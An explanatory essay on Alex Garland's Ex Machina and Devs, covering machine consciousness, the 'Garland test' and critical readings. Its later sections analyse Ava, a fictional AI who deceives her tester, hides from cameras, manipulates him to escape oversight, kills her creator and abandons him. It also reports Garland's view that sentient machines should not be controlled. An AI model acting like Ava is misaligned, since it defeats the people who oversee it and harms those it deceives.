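# Alex Garland on machine consciousness, manipulation and tech power in Ex Machina and Devs

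## Who is Alex Garland, and what happens in Ex Machina and Devs?

Alex Garland (born 1970) is a British novelist, screenwriter and director. He wrote and directed *Ex Machina* (2014), a film about a programmer who has to judge whether a robot is conscious, meaning whether it has experiences at all. He also wrote and directed *Devs* (2020), an eight-part television series about a technology company with a secret computer that can display the past and the future. In both stories, a rich founder controls the machine and the building that houses it. Garland has often discussed machine consciousness, free will and the people who run technology companies in interviews, always as an amateur. "I can't stress enough I'm a real layman", he said in Engadget's spring 2015 interview, *'Ex Machina' director embraces the rise of superintelligent AI*. Viewers have often drawn conclusions he does not share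 from the two works.

### From novels to screenplays

In *Alex Garland*, a long conversation in the American magazine Interview, Garland said he had wanted to be a foreign correspondent and had travelled in Asia looking for events to report. But the demand for objectivity paralysed him, and he had an urge "just to make stuff up". He put the stories he had gathered into *The Beach* (1996), a novel about young backpackers who join a hidden community on the coast of Thailand, with horrible results. It became a bestseller when he was 26, largely by word of mouth.

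Garland had meant the book as a criticism of backpacker culture, but some readers took it as a celebration. He brought this up when the magazine asked whether Ava, the robot in *Ex Machina*, is innocent or a manipulator. He said he had his own view of her but was used to people misreading his intentions, and he now tried to leave room in a story for the other side of the argument.

Garland's second novel, *The Tesseract* (1998), did less well. By then he had a lucrative contract for two more books, but he decided he did not want to write them, returned the money and told his baffled publisher that he was working on a zombie film. This was *28 Days Later* (2002), directed by Danny Boyle, who had already filmed *The Beach*. Boyle let Garland attend rehearsals and comment on the edit every week, so Garland learned much of a director's work before he directed a film himself. He published a short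 third novel, *The Coma*, in 2004, but by then he was working mainly in film. He wrote *Sunshine* (2007), again for Boyle, about a crew flying a bomb into the dying sun to restart it; *Never Let Me Go* (2010), from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel about children bred as organ donors; and *Dredd* (2012), from a British comic. *Ex Machina* was his first film with a director's credit, although Karl Urban, the star of *Dredd*, said in 2018 that Garland had in practice directed that film too.

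### How *Ex Machina* came about

Garland traces *Ex Machina* back to a childhood computer. He told Engadget that he used to write very simple programs on a ZX Spectrum, a cheap British home computer of the 1980s, so that it could answer three or four questions. For a moment the machine would seem sentient (he uses the word interchangeably with "conscious"), which gave him a "funny electric feeling", although he knew it wasn't because he had typed in the answers himself. The programmer in the film similarly responds to Ava, a far better machine, even though he knows what she is.

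Much later, Garland got into an argument with a friend whose main interest was neuroscience and who held that machines could never be sentient. Garland instinctively disagreed, and he told Motherboard, Vice's technology site, that the two went back and forth for "literally years". He did not know enough to answer the friend on the friend's terms, so he started to read, deliberately including opponents of his view such as the physicist Roger Penrose. The reading did not make him certain, and he told Interview that the friend "could easily be right".

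The idea for *Ex Machina* came to Garland during the preparations for *Dredd*, while he was struggling through a book on consciousness by the roboticist Murray Shanahan, who later advised on the script. He wrote a first draft quickly at about that time. He told Motherboard that he tries to finish any first draft in three to five days, before the voice that says "this isn't any good" can stop him, and that he expects only raw material from it. He set the draft aside to shoot and edit *Dredd*, then rewrote a large part of it. The two men had been completely different in the first version, and only the robot stayed the same. The technology boss, whom many people now see as the film's subject, therefore came only with the rewrite.

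These accounts all come from publicity for the American release in spring 2015, about four years after the first draft. They agree with one another, but they all rely on one man's memory.

Garland also wanted to avoid repeating a mistake he had made with *Sunshine*, which he told Robinson had been "too cavalier with the science" in *Alex Garland is fine with not having answers for Ex Machina's questions* (2015). He had intended *Sunshine* to be about the heat death of the universe (the far future in which no usable energy remains) and what it is like to face extinction, but he said the thinking behind it was sloppy and kept giving way to the hope of some adrenaline. He took at least half the blame. For *Ex Machina*, he gave the script to several people, asked each to test it in a different way, and told them to say if it was wrong. He wanted to throw out any idea that failed, rather than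 hear suggestions for making it work dramatically. Shanahan and the geneticist Adam Rutherford both consulted on the film. Advisers could check only so much, because no such robot existed. Garland conceded this and claimed rigour only about "some of the principles surrounding what might be the science".

*Never Let Me Go* had left Garland with a different worry, about tone. He thought the film kept to a single tone beautifully but was weaker for it, so he built what he calls "spikes" into the calm surface of *Ex Machina*. These include the nude scenes, which he described to Robinson as an attack on the viewer, and a sudden disco dance that cuts off just as the audience may be starting to enjoy it.

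Some of what people remember best about Ex Machina was not Garland's idea. He dislikes the theory that a director is the sole author of a film, and he credited Alicia Vikander, who plays Ava, with the way the robot moves. Vikander avoided mechanical movements and tried to do a perfect version of what humans do, because she thought perfection would itself look slightly wrong. She and the costume designer also had the main say over Ava's clothes. This makes it harder to read the film as a statement of Garland's opinions, because part of the impression that Ava has a mind comes from how Vikander chose to walk and tilt her head.

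The *Ex Machina* shoot took six weeks and the budget was 15 million dollars, according to *Arbeiderne som forsvant* (2026), an essay in the Norwegian film magazine Montages. The crew spent four weeks at Pinewood Studios near London and two in a Norwegian valley, at a hotel that stands in for the founder's house. Garland kept the cost down so that nobody could require him to add conventional action scenes.

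### The plot of *Ex Machina*

Caleb, a young programmer at the search-engine company Blue Book, wins a staff contest to spend a week at the remote home of Nathan, the company's founder and chief executive. Nathan lives there with Kyoko, a servant who never speaks. He tells Caleb that he has built a robot, Ava, and wants Caleb to test her. In the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge who cannot see the other party tries to tell a machine from a human by conversation. In Nathan's version, Caleb can see that Ava is a machine and must say whether she still seems conscious. They talk daily through a glass wall. Ava secretly causes power cuts that disable Nathan's cameras, and during them she warns Caleb that Nathan is lying to him. She also appears to be falling in love with Caleb. Caleb learns that Nathan means to wipe Ava's memory and build a newer model,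 finds footage of earlier female robots in captivity, and discovers that Kyoko is a robot too. He cuts open his own arm to make sure that he is human. He and Ava agree to escape together. Nathan, who has overheard them on a battery-powered camera, tells Caleb that the real test was whether Ava could use him to get out, that he picked Caleb for this, and that he thinks she has passed. But Caleb has already reprogrammed the doors to open in the next power cut, and Ava gets out. Nathan knocks Caleb out and breaks off Ava's forearm. Kyoko stabs Nathan in the back, and he strikes her down. Ava then takes the knife and kills him. She repairs herself with parts and skin from the older robots, puts on a dress, and leaves Caleb locked in the house, ignoring his shouts. The helicopter that was to take Caleb home takes Ava instead. In the last scene she stands at a busy city crossing, as she had told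 Caleb she wanted to, and disappears into the crowd.

### The reception of *Ex Machina*

Ex Machina opened in Britain in January 2015. Universal released it there but declined to do so in the United States, where the distributor A24 put it in cinemas that April. It earned about 38 million dollars worldwide. In 2016 it won the Academy Award for best visual effects, and Garland was nominated for best original screenplay. The effects team worked without green screens. The crew filmed Ava's scenes with and without Vikander, and artists then painted out parts of her body and filled in the room behind her.

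Most critics admired *Ex Machina*. On Rotten Tomatoes, 92% of its 289 reviews are favourable, and its weighted average on Metacritic is 78 out of 100. Critics who had doubts most often complained about the ending. Ignatiy Vishnevetsky thought a film of ideas had turned into a slasher thriller in its final scenes, and Steve Dalton found the ending muddled and rushed. Garland knew the slasher objection from *Sunshine*. When Robinson began to describe how thoughtfully that film starts, Garland interrupted to say that it then "goes off the rails and turns into a slasher flick". The objection is fair to *Ex Machina* only if the killing does not follow from what Ava wants and knows, and even Vishnevetsky did not call the ending unmotivated. The film remained well regarded, and in 2021 members of the American screenwriters' guilds voted its script the 50th best of the century so far.

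### *Devs*

Garland next directed *Annihilation* (2018), adapted from Jeff VanderMeer's novel about women scientists who enter a region where something is altering every living thing. Two years later he returned to the subject of a technology company with *Devs*, a series the American channel FX made for the streaming service Hulu. He wrote and directed all eight episodes. Sonoya Mizuno, who had played Kyoko in *Ex Machina*, played the lead.

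Lily is a software engineer at Amaya, a quantum-computing company near San Francisco. Her boyfriend, Sergei, disappears after joining its secret division, Devs. Forest, the company's founder, has caught him copying code for Russian intelligence, and Kenton, the head of security, has killed him and staged a suicide. Lily does not believe the story and investigates with the help of Jamie, a former boyfriend. At Devs, Forest and his chief designer, Katie, have built a machine that calculates and displays what happened at any moment in the past and what will happen next. Forest named the company after his young daughter, who died in a car crash. He wants her back, and he needs determinism to be true (the view that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens), because then he could not have prevented her death. Lyndon, the youngest programmer, sharpens the machine's blurred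 output by assuming the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome occurs in some branch of reality. Forest fires him, because a daughter from another branch would not be exactly his own. Stewart, an older colleague, later applies Lyndon's method to the whole system, and it works. When Lyndon asks for his job back, Katie invites him to prove his faith in many worlds by balancing on the railing of a high dam, and he falls to his death. Kenton murders Jamie and is about to kill Lily when a Russian agent kills him. The machine has predicted that Lily will come to Devs, shoot Forest in the glass lift that leads to it, and die there herself. She comes and watches the prediction, but throws the gun away instead of shooting him. Stewart, who has decided that somebody must stop the project, then switches off the system that holds the lift up, and Lily and Forest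 both die in the fall. Katie restores them inside the machine's simulation, where Forest has his wife and daughter again and Lily, who remembers everything, goes to find Jamie.

Critics liked the series somewhat less than the film. On Rotten Tomatoes, 82% of the series' reviews are favourable, and Metacritic gives it 71 out of 100.

### Since *Devs*

Garland's films since then have mostly not been about computers. *Men* (2022) is a horror film about a widow in an English village. *Civil War* (2024) follows journalists across the United States during a civil war, and *Warfare* (2025), which he wrote and directed with the Iraq veteran Ray Mendoza, reconstructs a single military operation. He also wrote *28 Years Later* (2025) and *The Bone Temple* (2026), both sequels to his first screenplay. In 2024 he said he would not direct again for the foreseeable future, but he has since shot an adaptation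 of the video game *Elden Ring*, which is due in March 2028.

Garland is returning to science fiction. Taylor (2026), in *Zendaya to Star in Alex Garland's Untitled Sci-Fi Film at A24*, reported on 15 October that he would write and direct a film to be shot in 2027. Franklin (2026), in *Zendaya Joins Alex Garland's Next Sci-Fi Film*, reported that the plot details were "very much under wraps". By 2 December Emma D'Arcy had joined the cast, but The A.V. Club's *Alex Garland tosses House Of The Dragon's Emma D'Arcy into his Zendaya...* still reported no title or story. Whether the film involves artificial intelligence is not yet public.

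## Does Garland think a machine could be conscious, and what does the film's test show?

Garland thinks machines will probably become conscious, although he has said that a friend who disputes this could be right. He told Robinson in 2015 that "I think one day we will" have a self-aware machine. He did not think any machine of the time came close, and told Engadget that "Siri doesn't have any fucking sentience". News outlets had recently reported that a program had passed the Turing test, which Garland thought was a ridiculous claim. He added that even a real pass would show only that the machine had passed the test.

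Garland expects a machine's mind to be unlike a human one, and he compared it with a dog's. He said a dog is something like us because it recognises itself in the mirror, but we do not really know what it is like to be a dog. Dogs generally fail the mirror test, but his comparison does not depend on that claim. He tried to imagine one such difference in Ava. Humans often cannot say why they are angry or afraid, but Ava could always give the reason if asked. Garland thought this might make her better than a human being.

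Garland's argument with his friend stalled over qualia, the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks or how pain feels. If no physical process can account for qualia, there is little reason to expect that building the right machine would produce them. Garland came to suspect that qualia might not exist, which would remove the difficulty, but he then has to explain what a sentient machine would have that Siri lacks.

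Garland came closest to an answer in March 2020, in an interview with Lex Fridman, an AI researcher and podcast host. He said that consciousness exists but may be very different from what people instinctively take it to be, and he suspected that it would "turn out to be less than we thought". He avoided calling it special, because the word "nudges towards metaphysics and maybe even magic". He also rejected panpsychism, the idea that everything is conscious to some degree. These views are consistent with what he had said five years earlier. It is unclear whether chatbots have since changed his mind. When BroBible asked him about ChatGPT in *We Asked ‘Ex Machina’ Director Alex Garland About ChatGPT’s New Ability* (2025), he talked about the people who run AI companies.

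### Penrose, Shanahan and the physical mind

Garland's friend sided with Penrose. Garland summarised their position in Scientific American's *The Inner Lives of Robots*, an interview from April 2015. They think there is something about consciousness that nobody yet understands, and that whoever comes to understand it will find that it rules out a sentient machine. Garland called the idea of his arguing against Penrose "ridiculous", but he found an opposing view in Murray Shanahan's book *Embodiment and the Inner Life* (2010). In Garland's paraphrase, Shanahan proposes to treat consciousness as physical and keep going until he hits "a brick wall of metaphysics", which he does not expect to happen.

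Shanahan's confidence comes largely from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, whose argument he sets out in *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024). If a word named a sensation that only one person could ever check, nobody else could tell whether it was used correctly, so it could have no place in a shared language. But "pain" and "conscious" do have a place in our shared language, so their meaning must depend on what people can observe of one another's bodies, brains and behaviour. Shanahan concludes that it makes no sense to look for a further fact about consciousness that is hidden from everyone else, though he does not conclude that experience is an illusion.

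Wittgenstein's argument does not refute Penrose, at least as Garland reports him, because an undiscovered physical process in the brain would be a public fact like any other. A physicalist (someone who thinks everything, including the mind, is physical) can consistently hold that brains have the physics needed for consciousness and computers lack it.

In *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, Shanahan (2015) challenges neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, which scores a system by how far the whole influences the parts while each part keeps its own function. Tononi and his colleague Christof Koch hold that an ordinary digital computer would score very low, and so experience nothing, even while perfectly simulating a human brain. Shanahan imagines tiny devices replacing Tononi's neurons with digital equivalents, one at a time and without his knowledge.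 Shanahan assumes that Tononi's behaviour stays the same, so Tononi still insists that he is conscious. If he then sees a scan of his own head, he must either deny his consciousness or give up the theory. Shanahan also imagines offering him $10,000 to be tortured while his brain is digital, with the memory wiped afterwards. The theory implies that he would feel nothing, but Shanahan doubts that anyone would accept. This second argument is weak, because someone who is only fairly sure of a theory has good reason not to risk torture on it.

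The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, rejects the replacement story at its first step. Some neurons apparently fire to clear away metabolic waste, so a perfect silicon substitute would need a silicon metabolism too. Seth thinks that what a brain does cannot be separated from what it is made of, and that consciousness probably depends on being alive. He admits that he has no decisive argument and that most theorists disagree with him. On the general question, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel writes in *AI and Consciousness* that "Experts do not know and you do not know". Garland's expectation is reasonable, but the question remains unresolved.

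### How the test came into the film

One of the people Garland asked to check his script objected that a Turing test needs blind controls, which Caleb's sessions with Ava lack. Garland kept Ava visible and wrote the objection into the dialogue. Caleb points out that the sessions aren't a Turing test, and Nathan replies that they are past that stage because Ava would easily pass one. He says the point now is to "see if you still feel she has consciousness".

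Shanahan named this procedure the Garland test and thought Nathan's line made an important philosophical point. In Y Combinator's *Ex Machina's Scientific Advisor* (2017), he claimed almost no credit for the script, saying it was about 95% done when he first saw it and that he made only tiny corrections to a few phrases. Garland did not name the adviser who raised the point about blind controls, and nothing in Shanahan's account suggests that it was him. Shanahan thought his main contribution was perhaps the book he had already written. He would like to think that one feature of the story came from it: Caleb comes to treat Ava as conscious by spending time with her, rather than by taking notes and reaching a conclusion. Shanahan also wrote some of the code on Caleb's screen, which prints the book's ISBN.

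### What a pass is worth

Seth had admired the film when it came out. In his NeuroBanter blog post *Ex Machina* (2015), he wrote that the film exposes the Turing test as "a test of the human, not of the machine". Nathan's version of the test fits this description even better, because its result is what Caleb reports feeling.

A judge's feeling that a machine is conscious can still be evidence that it is, if conscious machines produce that feeling more often than machines that are not conscious. People's sense that a stranger is in pain is also just a feeling in the observer, and it is often right.

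Some invented numbers, purely for illustration, show how much depends on this. Take 1,000 machines and suppose that 100 of them are conscious, so that before any test the chance that a given machine is conscious is 10%. Suppose that 90% of the conscious machines pass, and 60% of the others. Then 90 conscious machines pass along with 540 that are not conscious, and the chance that a machine which has passed is conscious is 90 in 630, or about 14%. A pass has told the judge something, but not much. (A fail would tell more. Only 10 of the 370 machines that fail are conscious, which is under 3%.)

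Suppose instead that the makers built every machine to win the judge over, and that 90% pass whether or not they are conscious. The passes then come from 90 conscious machines and 810 others, so the chance that a machine that passes is conscious stays at 10%. Ava seems closer to this second case. Nathan's hidden purpose was to see whether she could use Caleb to escape, so she had good reason to seem conscious to him whether or not she was.

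Nobody can measure the pass rates by experiment, because that would require knowing beforehand which machines are conscious. People have to estimate them from the theory they already hold. Someone who agrees with Seth will start with a probability well below 10% and expect machines with no experiences to pass often, so a pass will barely change their estimate. Garland does not treat a pass as proof. When Fridman asked in the 2020 interview whether seeming conscious meant being conscious, Garland said no, and that humans are particularly bad judges because they are "so quick to project sentience" into things without it.

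Shanahan would object to the arithmetic because it assumes a fact about each machine that is independent of anything people could find out. In the 2015 paper, he argues that we must wait until we meet human-level AI, and then work out by observing and interacting with it whether to treat it as conscious. He later gives the octopus as an example. Divers and scientists spent years watching octopuses, a British government report found that the animals met seven of eight criteria for sentience, and in 2022 Parliament passed a law that recognises them as sentient. People reached this conclusion without access to an octopus's mind. Shanahan describes the Garland test as neutral about whether the machine is "really" conscious. He expects a society to settle such questions through long acquaintance and the study of mechanisms, if it settles them at all.

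This account fairly describes how people came to think differently about octopuses, but it is less reassuring about machines, because nobody designed octopuses to be liked. If a company builds a machine to please the people who live with it, those people may well come to treat it as conscious, and more time with it would only strengthen the habit. Shanahan's approach would then have to rely much more on studying the machine's mechanisms than on people's experience of living with it.

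### The private smile and the missing shot

Garland put a better test in the film, and in 2020 he was slightly annoyed that nobody had noticed it. After Ava has escaped from her rooms, just before she leaves the building, she looks over her shoulder and smiles, with no one there to see it. Garland told Fridman that a smile somebody makes only for themselves is the best indication of an inner state, and that Ava's "was the answer to the test".

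The idea has some merit, because a machine that acts conscious only to persuade a judge has no reason to smile in an empty room. Such behaviour should therefore distinguish it from a conscious machine better than conversation does, though not perfectly. A machine built to move like a human might smile out of habit, whether or not it felt anything.

Shanahan saw Ava's smile in an early cut and advised Garland to remove it because it was "too human". He told Y Combinator that Garland thought it important to keep, and guessed that Garland would lean towards the view that Ava is conscious in the way that we are, because otherwise she would have no reason to smile to herself. This guess goes further than what Garland said. In 2020 Garland called Ava "a conscious being with a consciousness different from mine", and took the smile as evidence of her sentience, "whatever that sentience was".

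A shot that Garland left out would have made the difference clearer. The published script presents the moment when Ava speaks to the helicopter pilot from her point of view. As Shanahan remembers it, waveforms and facial recognition vectors were to flutter across the screen, and the script calls the effect "utterly alien". An early cut included a crude version. Shanahan believes, though he is not certain, that the filmmakers dropped it because it did not work very well. He thinks the shot would have made viewers much less inclined to see Ava as conscious in a straightforward, human way, while leaving it possible that she was conscious and could suffer. Because the finished film keeps her smile but omits this shot, Ava seems more human in it than in Garland's own description of her.

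### The Garland test after chatbots

Shanahan returned to the test with two psychiatric researchers at King's College London in *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan, 2026). They write that current systems have already passed it for a significant proportion of users around the world. They compare this with trials of open-label placebos, in which a pill with no active ingredient can affect patients who know it is a placebo.

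They also distinguish several versions of the test. In the weak Garland test, the user knows that the other party is artificial but may have no idea how it works. In the strong one, the user understands the mechanism at a reasonable technical level. Caleb's test is mostly the weak kind, because Nathan shows him what Ava's brain is made of but refuses to explain how she works. In the anti-Garland test, the AI must tell the user repeatedly that it is not conscious, and it passes if the user comes to believe that it is conscious and is trying to hide it. Such a user takes a denial as a sign of deceit, not as evidence against consciousness, so nothing the machine could say would change the user's mind.

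Pollak and colleagues do not directly measure how many people current systems convince. Their closest evidence is polling. They report that around 10% of adults believe AI is already conscious, citing a 2025 YouGov poll, and that a similar proportion think it may become so, citing the AI, Morality, and Sentience survey and a 2026 paper by Pauketat and colleagues. These figures are only a rough guide. The YouGov question asked how likely it was that AI systems would "eventually develop consciousness", which a person can answer without ever having talked to a chatbot. According to the title of the Pauketat paper, samples from Prolific, an online panel, may misestimate some attitudes to AI.

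A poll of beliefs may also fail to measure what Nathan asked Caleb, which was whether he still *felt* that Ava was conscious. People can feel that a machine is conscious without believing it, as the young Garland did with his ZX Spectrum. Seth compares such feelings to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length still look unequal after one has measured them. If he is right, far more people could feel that a chatbot is conscious than would say so to a pollster.

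Shanahan, who named the test, does not think that passing it makes a chatbot conscious. In 2024 he argued that a system without a body is not yet even a candidate for consciousness, because people cannot share a world with it as they can with an octopus or a robot. He regards such a system's stated wish to survive as role play, since it has no body or personal history to preserve. On his account, millions of people could sincerely pass a machine even though the word "conscious" does not properly apply to it.

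### Rights, danger and successors

Garland told Scientific American that people who create conscious machines should not try to control them. "If they're sentient, they have rights", he said. In January 2015 a group of leading AI scientists met in Puerto Rico and signed a letter which, as Garland understood it, promised to ensure that AIs do what people want. He agreed with that aim only if the machines were not self-aware. In *Alex Garland on Artificial Intelligence*, Catherine Bray's interview for the film's backers Film4, he said that if a machine had the same kind of consciousness as people, he could see no meaningful difference between its consciousness and a child's. He also rejected intelligence as the basis for rights, because stupid people would then have fewer rights than clever ones.

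The comparison with children also explains why Garland is calm about making such a machine. He told The Independent that people create new consciousness all the time by having children, and that he saw nothing "inherently bad" in doing it with a machine. But parents have been children themselves and know roughly what will hurt one. By Garland's own account, a machine's mind would be hard to understand, so its makers might cause it great suffering without noticing. Seth thinks deliberately creating conscious machines would be an ethical disaster because it could multiply new forms of suffering very fast. He also warns that if people give rights to machines that only seem conscious, they lose the ability to switch them off and nobody gains.

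Garland accepts that AI is dangerous and compares it to nuclear power, which he supports. He told Engadget that he could see the problem with a superintelligence that controlled drones and decided whom to kill. But he found it plausible that an AI might allocate drugs and money well in Britain's National Health Service, free from some kinds of political pressure. Human intelligence is also extremely dangerous when someone like Stalin or Pol Pot has power, and he takes this as a reason to put checks and balances on AI rather than refuse to build it.

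Checks and balances are not obviously compatible with the claim that nobody should control a sentient machine. In the 2020 interview Garland went further and said that people can only give one another rules to live by, whereas with a machine "you could enforce those things". The positions are compatible if he means that a machine should live under law, as adults with rights do, but not if he means building obedience into its mind, which nobody would accept for a child. Garland has not said which kinds of enforcement he would accept.

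Garland's most ambitious claim is that AIs could continue humanity into the distant future. He told Robinson that he sees them much as people see their children, and that almost the first thing people ask of their children is that they outlive them. He said humans are going to die on this planet, apart perhaps from a few on Mars, and "AIs might be all of us that survive". He told Bray that people could not escape by spaceship because the journey would take some 600,000 years, and any travellers who survived would have evolved into another species by the end. He sounded more hopeful by 2020, when he told Fridman that leaving the solar system was humanity's only long-term future and that it would sadden him if people never did. He thought future generations might be people, machines or some mixture of the two.

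The comparison is flawed because parents want their children to have good lives, not only to outlast them. If Seth is right about consciousness, a civilisation of digital machines could spread through the galaxy without anybody there to experience it, and it is hard to see why that should comfort a parent. Even conscious successors might care about nothing that people value, and Garland can only hope that AIs would be "more reasonable than we are". He could answer that if humans are bound to die out anyway, a successor that may be conscious is better than none. That is a fair reply if humans are already dying out, but he also asks why anyone would want to stand in the machines' way, and that question could come up while there are still people to displace. Those people would need to know whether the machines had any experiences, and the Garland test would show only how people felt about that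 question.

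## Why does Ava deceive Caleb, and how have viewers read it?

Ava deceives Caleb because she wants to get out of Nathan's house and he is the only person who might help her. The plot leaves open whether she feels anything, and viewers disagree about how to read her. Garland sees her as a prisoner escaping from two men who never properly asked what she was thinking, while others see a machine that manipulates the person sent to evaluate it and then leaves him to die.

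### How the deception works

Caleb starts out testing Ava carefully. On the second morning he tells Nathan that talking to her is like testing a chess computer only by playing chess, because good moves don't show that the computer knows what chess is. Nathan tells Caleb to drop the textbook approach and consider instead how Ava feels about him. Caleb never finds a way to test whether Ava has that kind of understanding, and he gradually stops trying.

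On the second day, Ava complains that their conversations are one-sided and starts asking Caleb questions. She learns that he is single, has no siblings, and lost both parents in a car crash when he was 15. Then the power fails, and with the cameras off she tells him that Nathan is not his friend and that he shouldn't trust anything Nathan says. When the power returns, she is talking about books as if she had been doing so throughout. Caleb has just watched her deceive Nathan fluently, but he treats what she said as a confidence. At dinner Nathan, who runs the test, asks what happened during the power cut, and Caleb hides it by answering "Nothing".

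In the third session Ava puts on clothes that cover her machinery, says she would like to go on a date, and asks whether Caleb is attracted to her. She tells him that his expressions suggest he is. Caleb is suspicious and asks Nathan whether her sexuality is a diversion, like a stage magician's attractive assistant. Nathan, who arranged the diversion, assures him that Ava is not pretending.

Caleb then tells Ava that he is there to find out whether she is conscious or only simulating it, so she knows what he is looking for. During the next power cut, he wonders whether Nathan is staging the cuts to spy on them. Ava says she causes them herself, by reversing the flow of power when she charges her batteries, "so we can see how we behave when we're unobserved". In the fifth session, she tests him openly by catching him in two small lies and asking whether he is a good person and what will happen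 to her if she fails. When he says it isn't up to him, she asks why it should be up to anyone, and whether he has people who might switch him off.

Much of what Ava tells Caleb is true. Nathan does lie to him and, as Nathan soon tells Caleb, does intend to wipe her memory. Caleb gets Nathan drunk, takes his keycard and finds footage of the earlier robots. One of them, Jade, repeatedly asks why Nathan won't let her out, then beats on the glass until her arms break. The footage is strong evidence about Nathan but much weaker evidence about Ava's mind. By then Caleb has stopped asking about her mind and is planning only her escape.

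Caleb tells Ava to cut the power at ten that night, and says that by then he will have got Nathan drunk again and reprogrammed the locks. The plan he describes would leave Nathan and Kyoko shut in the house. In fact Caleb changed the locks the day before because he guessed that Nathan was listening, so he too has learned to stage a conversation for a hidden audience.

### What Nathan's test measured

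Nathan had torn up one of Ava's drawings in front of the cameras, which gave her proof of his cruelty to show Caleb. It also gave him cover to install a battery-powered camera, and he used it to listen to them. He now tells Caleb that Ava was "a rat in a maze" with one way out, and that using it required self-awareness, imagination, manipulation, sexuality and empathy. He also suggests that she was only pretending to like Caleb, though he had earlier said the opposite. He had reasons to lie both times, so neither statement is reliable evidence of her feelings. The ending shows that Ava did not want Caleb with her, but she may still have liked him.

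Nathan's result is less impressive than he claims because he arranged so much of it. He chose a lonely man with no family, used the man's search history to design Ava's face, and behaved badly enough to make a rescue seem necessary. In *Mind Games* (The New Atlantis, 2017), Charles T. Rubin finds it odd that Nathan invents a new test and then cheats on it, when by his own account Ava could have passed the ordinary one. Rubin also points out that Caleb takes Kyoko for human although she never speaks. By Nathan's standard, that is nearly as good a pass as Ava's, and it suggests that the result depends heavily on what the judge expects to see.

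The test was also needlessly dangerous. Nathan had his answer as soon as Caleb promised to help Ava, so Caleb did not need to be able to open the doors. Nathan relied mainly on knowing the plan in advance, which failed to protect him because Caleb had already carried out the important part. When Nathan meets Ava in the corridor, he orders her back to her room and, as Rubin notes, seems to expect her to obey. Rubin thinks Nathan made Ava in his own image, since he was willing to deceive and chose to count deception as a sign of consciousness. Nathan should have expected Ava to be manipulative because his test rewarded manipulation.

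### Prisoner or dangerous machine

Garland told Motherboard that "the protagonist of the film is the machine", and that he deliberately led viewers to think it was Caleb. He wanted them to ask why Caleb, whose job is to understand what is happening in Ava's head, starts thinking about himself in relation to her. Garland thinks that people who care about others only in relation to themselves can switch off empathy almost completely. He told NPR that he made the film "more in defense of artificial intelligence" and that its anxiety was directed at the humans. When Robinson called it a horror film, Garland answered that "the horror is with people". He also used the sound design to give Ava a "slightly nursery" quality, meant to suggest innocence.

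Several scenes support him. Jade's footage shows what captivity does to these machines, and Ava stands to lose her memory. Before she attacks Nathan, she asks whether he will ever let her out if she goes back to her room. He says yes, but she evidently doesn't believe him.

Garland also claims that the machines empathise with each other, which is harder to defend. Ava and Kyoko appear to reach an understanding just before the killing, but viewers cannot hear their exchange. Ava may have comforted Kyoko or recruited her as she recruited Caleb. After the killing, Ava takes skin from Jade's body, glances at Kyoko on the floor, and leaves.

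The other reading treats the film as a warning. The AI commentator Azeem Azhar compared it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that people would struggle to control an AI capable of strategy, or to know what it would do once free. The scenes that best support this reading are those in which Ava instantly returns to small talk when the cameras come back on, and in which she is indifferent to Caleb's shouts at the end. When Scientific American put a similar reading to Garland, he objected to controlling sentient machines, but that objection is compatible with the claim that control would fail.

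Garland took Ava's private smile as a sign of an inner life, but nothing in the plot proves that she has one. To escape, Ava has to predict what Caleb will do, hide things from the cameras and pursue one aim for a week. A machine that could do this without feeling anything would be just as dangerous, and Caleb would still end up locked in. But Garland's defence of Ava requires her to have experiences, because otherwise Nathan wronged nobody by holding her captive and nothing justified the two men's deaths.

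Even if Ava is conscious, she still needs a justification for abandoning Caleb. J. A. Micheline, in *Ex Machina: A (White) Feminist Parable for Our Time*, argues that she had to do it. Caleb knew that Kyoko was also a captive but left her out of his plan, and Micheline concludes that he wanted Ava for himself more than he wanted to right a wrong. That gives Ava good reason to distrust him, but it hardly justifies leaving him to starve. A stronger defence is that Caleb is the only living person in the house who knows what she is, and could have her recaptured. Rubin asks whether Ava would have been any less human-like if she had shown some gratitude. She would not have been, since plenty of humans in her position would have let Caleb out.

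### A female body for a male judge

Some critics thought Garland objectified women as Nathan does. The New Statesman's interviewer admired the film as a deconstruction of male power fantasies, but objected that Garland had to objectify Ava to criticise objectification. Ava looks at her naked body in a mirror and other naked women appear, while the men stay at least partly clothed. Natalie Wilson, in "*Ex Machina*'s Failure to Be Radical", complained that the men in the story are human while the women are machines for sex, and called Ava the antithesis of a feminist cyborg.

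In *Feminus Ex Machina*, published in the Los Angeles Review of Books, Marysia Jonsson and Aro Velmet argue that film-makers have usually perfected the bodies of female AIs and left intelligence to disembodied computers such as HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Ava fits this tradition only in part, since she outwits both men. Micheline sees her as an excellent metaphor for objectification because a man designs her to suit another man's tastes and she pursues her own goals anyway.

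Garland told the New Statesman that adding naked men out of nervousness would have undermined a film about the objectification of women. He ignored advice to balance the nudity because he wanted to show the inequality. Garland meant viewers to feel attacked by the scenes, but a viewer who simply enjoys them won't, and his intentions don't change what that viewer sees. Garland says it isn't up to him to decide whether the film is misogynistic.

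Garland was more interested in where gender resides. In Gizmodo's *Director Alex Garland Explains Why Ex Machina Is So Disturbingly Sexy*, he said that one could easily argue that Ava has no gender, yet "he" feels wrong for her and "it" feels disrespectful. He told Robinson that if someone moved her mind into a male body, people would immediately want to say "he". He also doubts that male and female consciousness differ at all. He treats Ava's attractiveness as a separate matter, and thinks the fetishisation of women in their early twenties is one of the things that stop Caleb and the audience from asking what Ava is thinking.

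This describes Caleb well, but it doesn't explain why designers so often make obedient machines female. Deborah Cameron, a professor of linguistics at Oxford, told the New Statesman that most people prefer a female voice on a satnav. They say they want it to be "approachable", which she takes to mean subservient. If she is right, a machine's gender depends more on what customers want from it than on its mind.

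### Kyoko

Sharon Chang, in *How Ex Machina Abuses Women of Color and Nobody Cares*, was angriest about Kyoko, the silent Asian servant whom Nathan shouts at and uses for sex. Chang kept waiting for the film to make a point about this stereotype, and decided that it never did. She also objected to the treatment of Jasmine, a Black robot whose naked body is never shown with a head, and to the scene in which Ava, who looks white, covers herself in Jade's Asian skin. The Asian American magazine Hyphen (2015) found that few reviews mentioned Kyoko.

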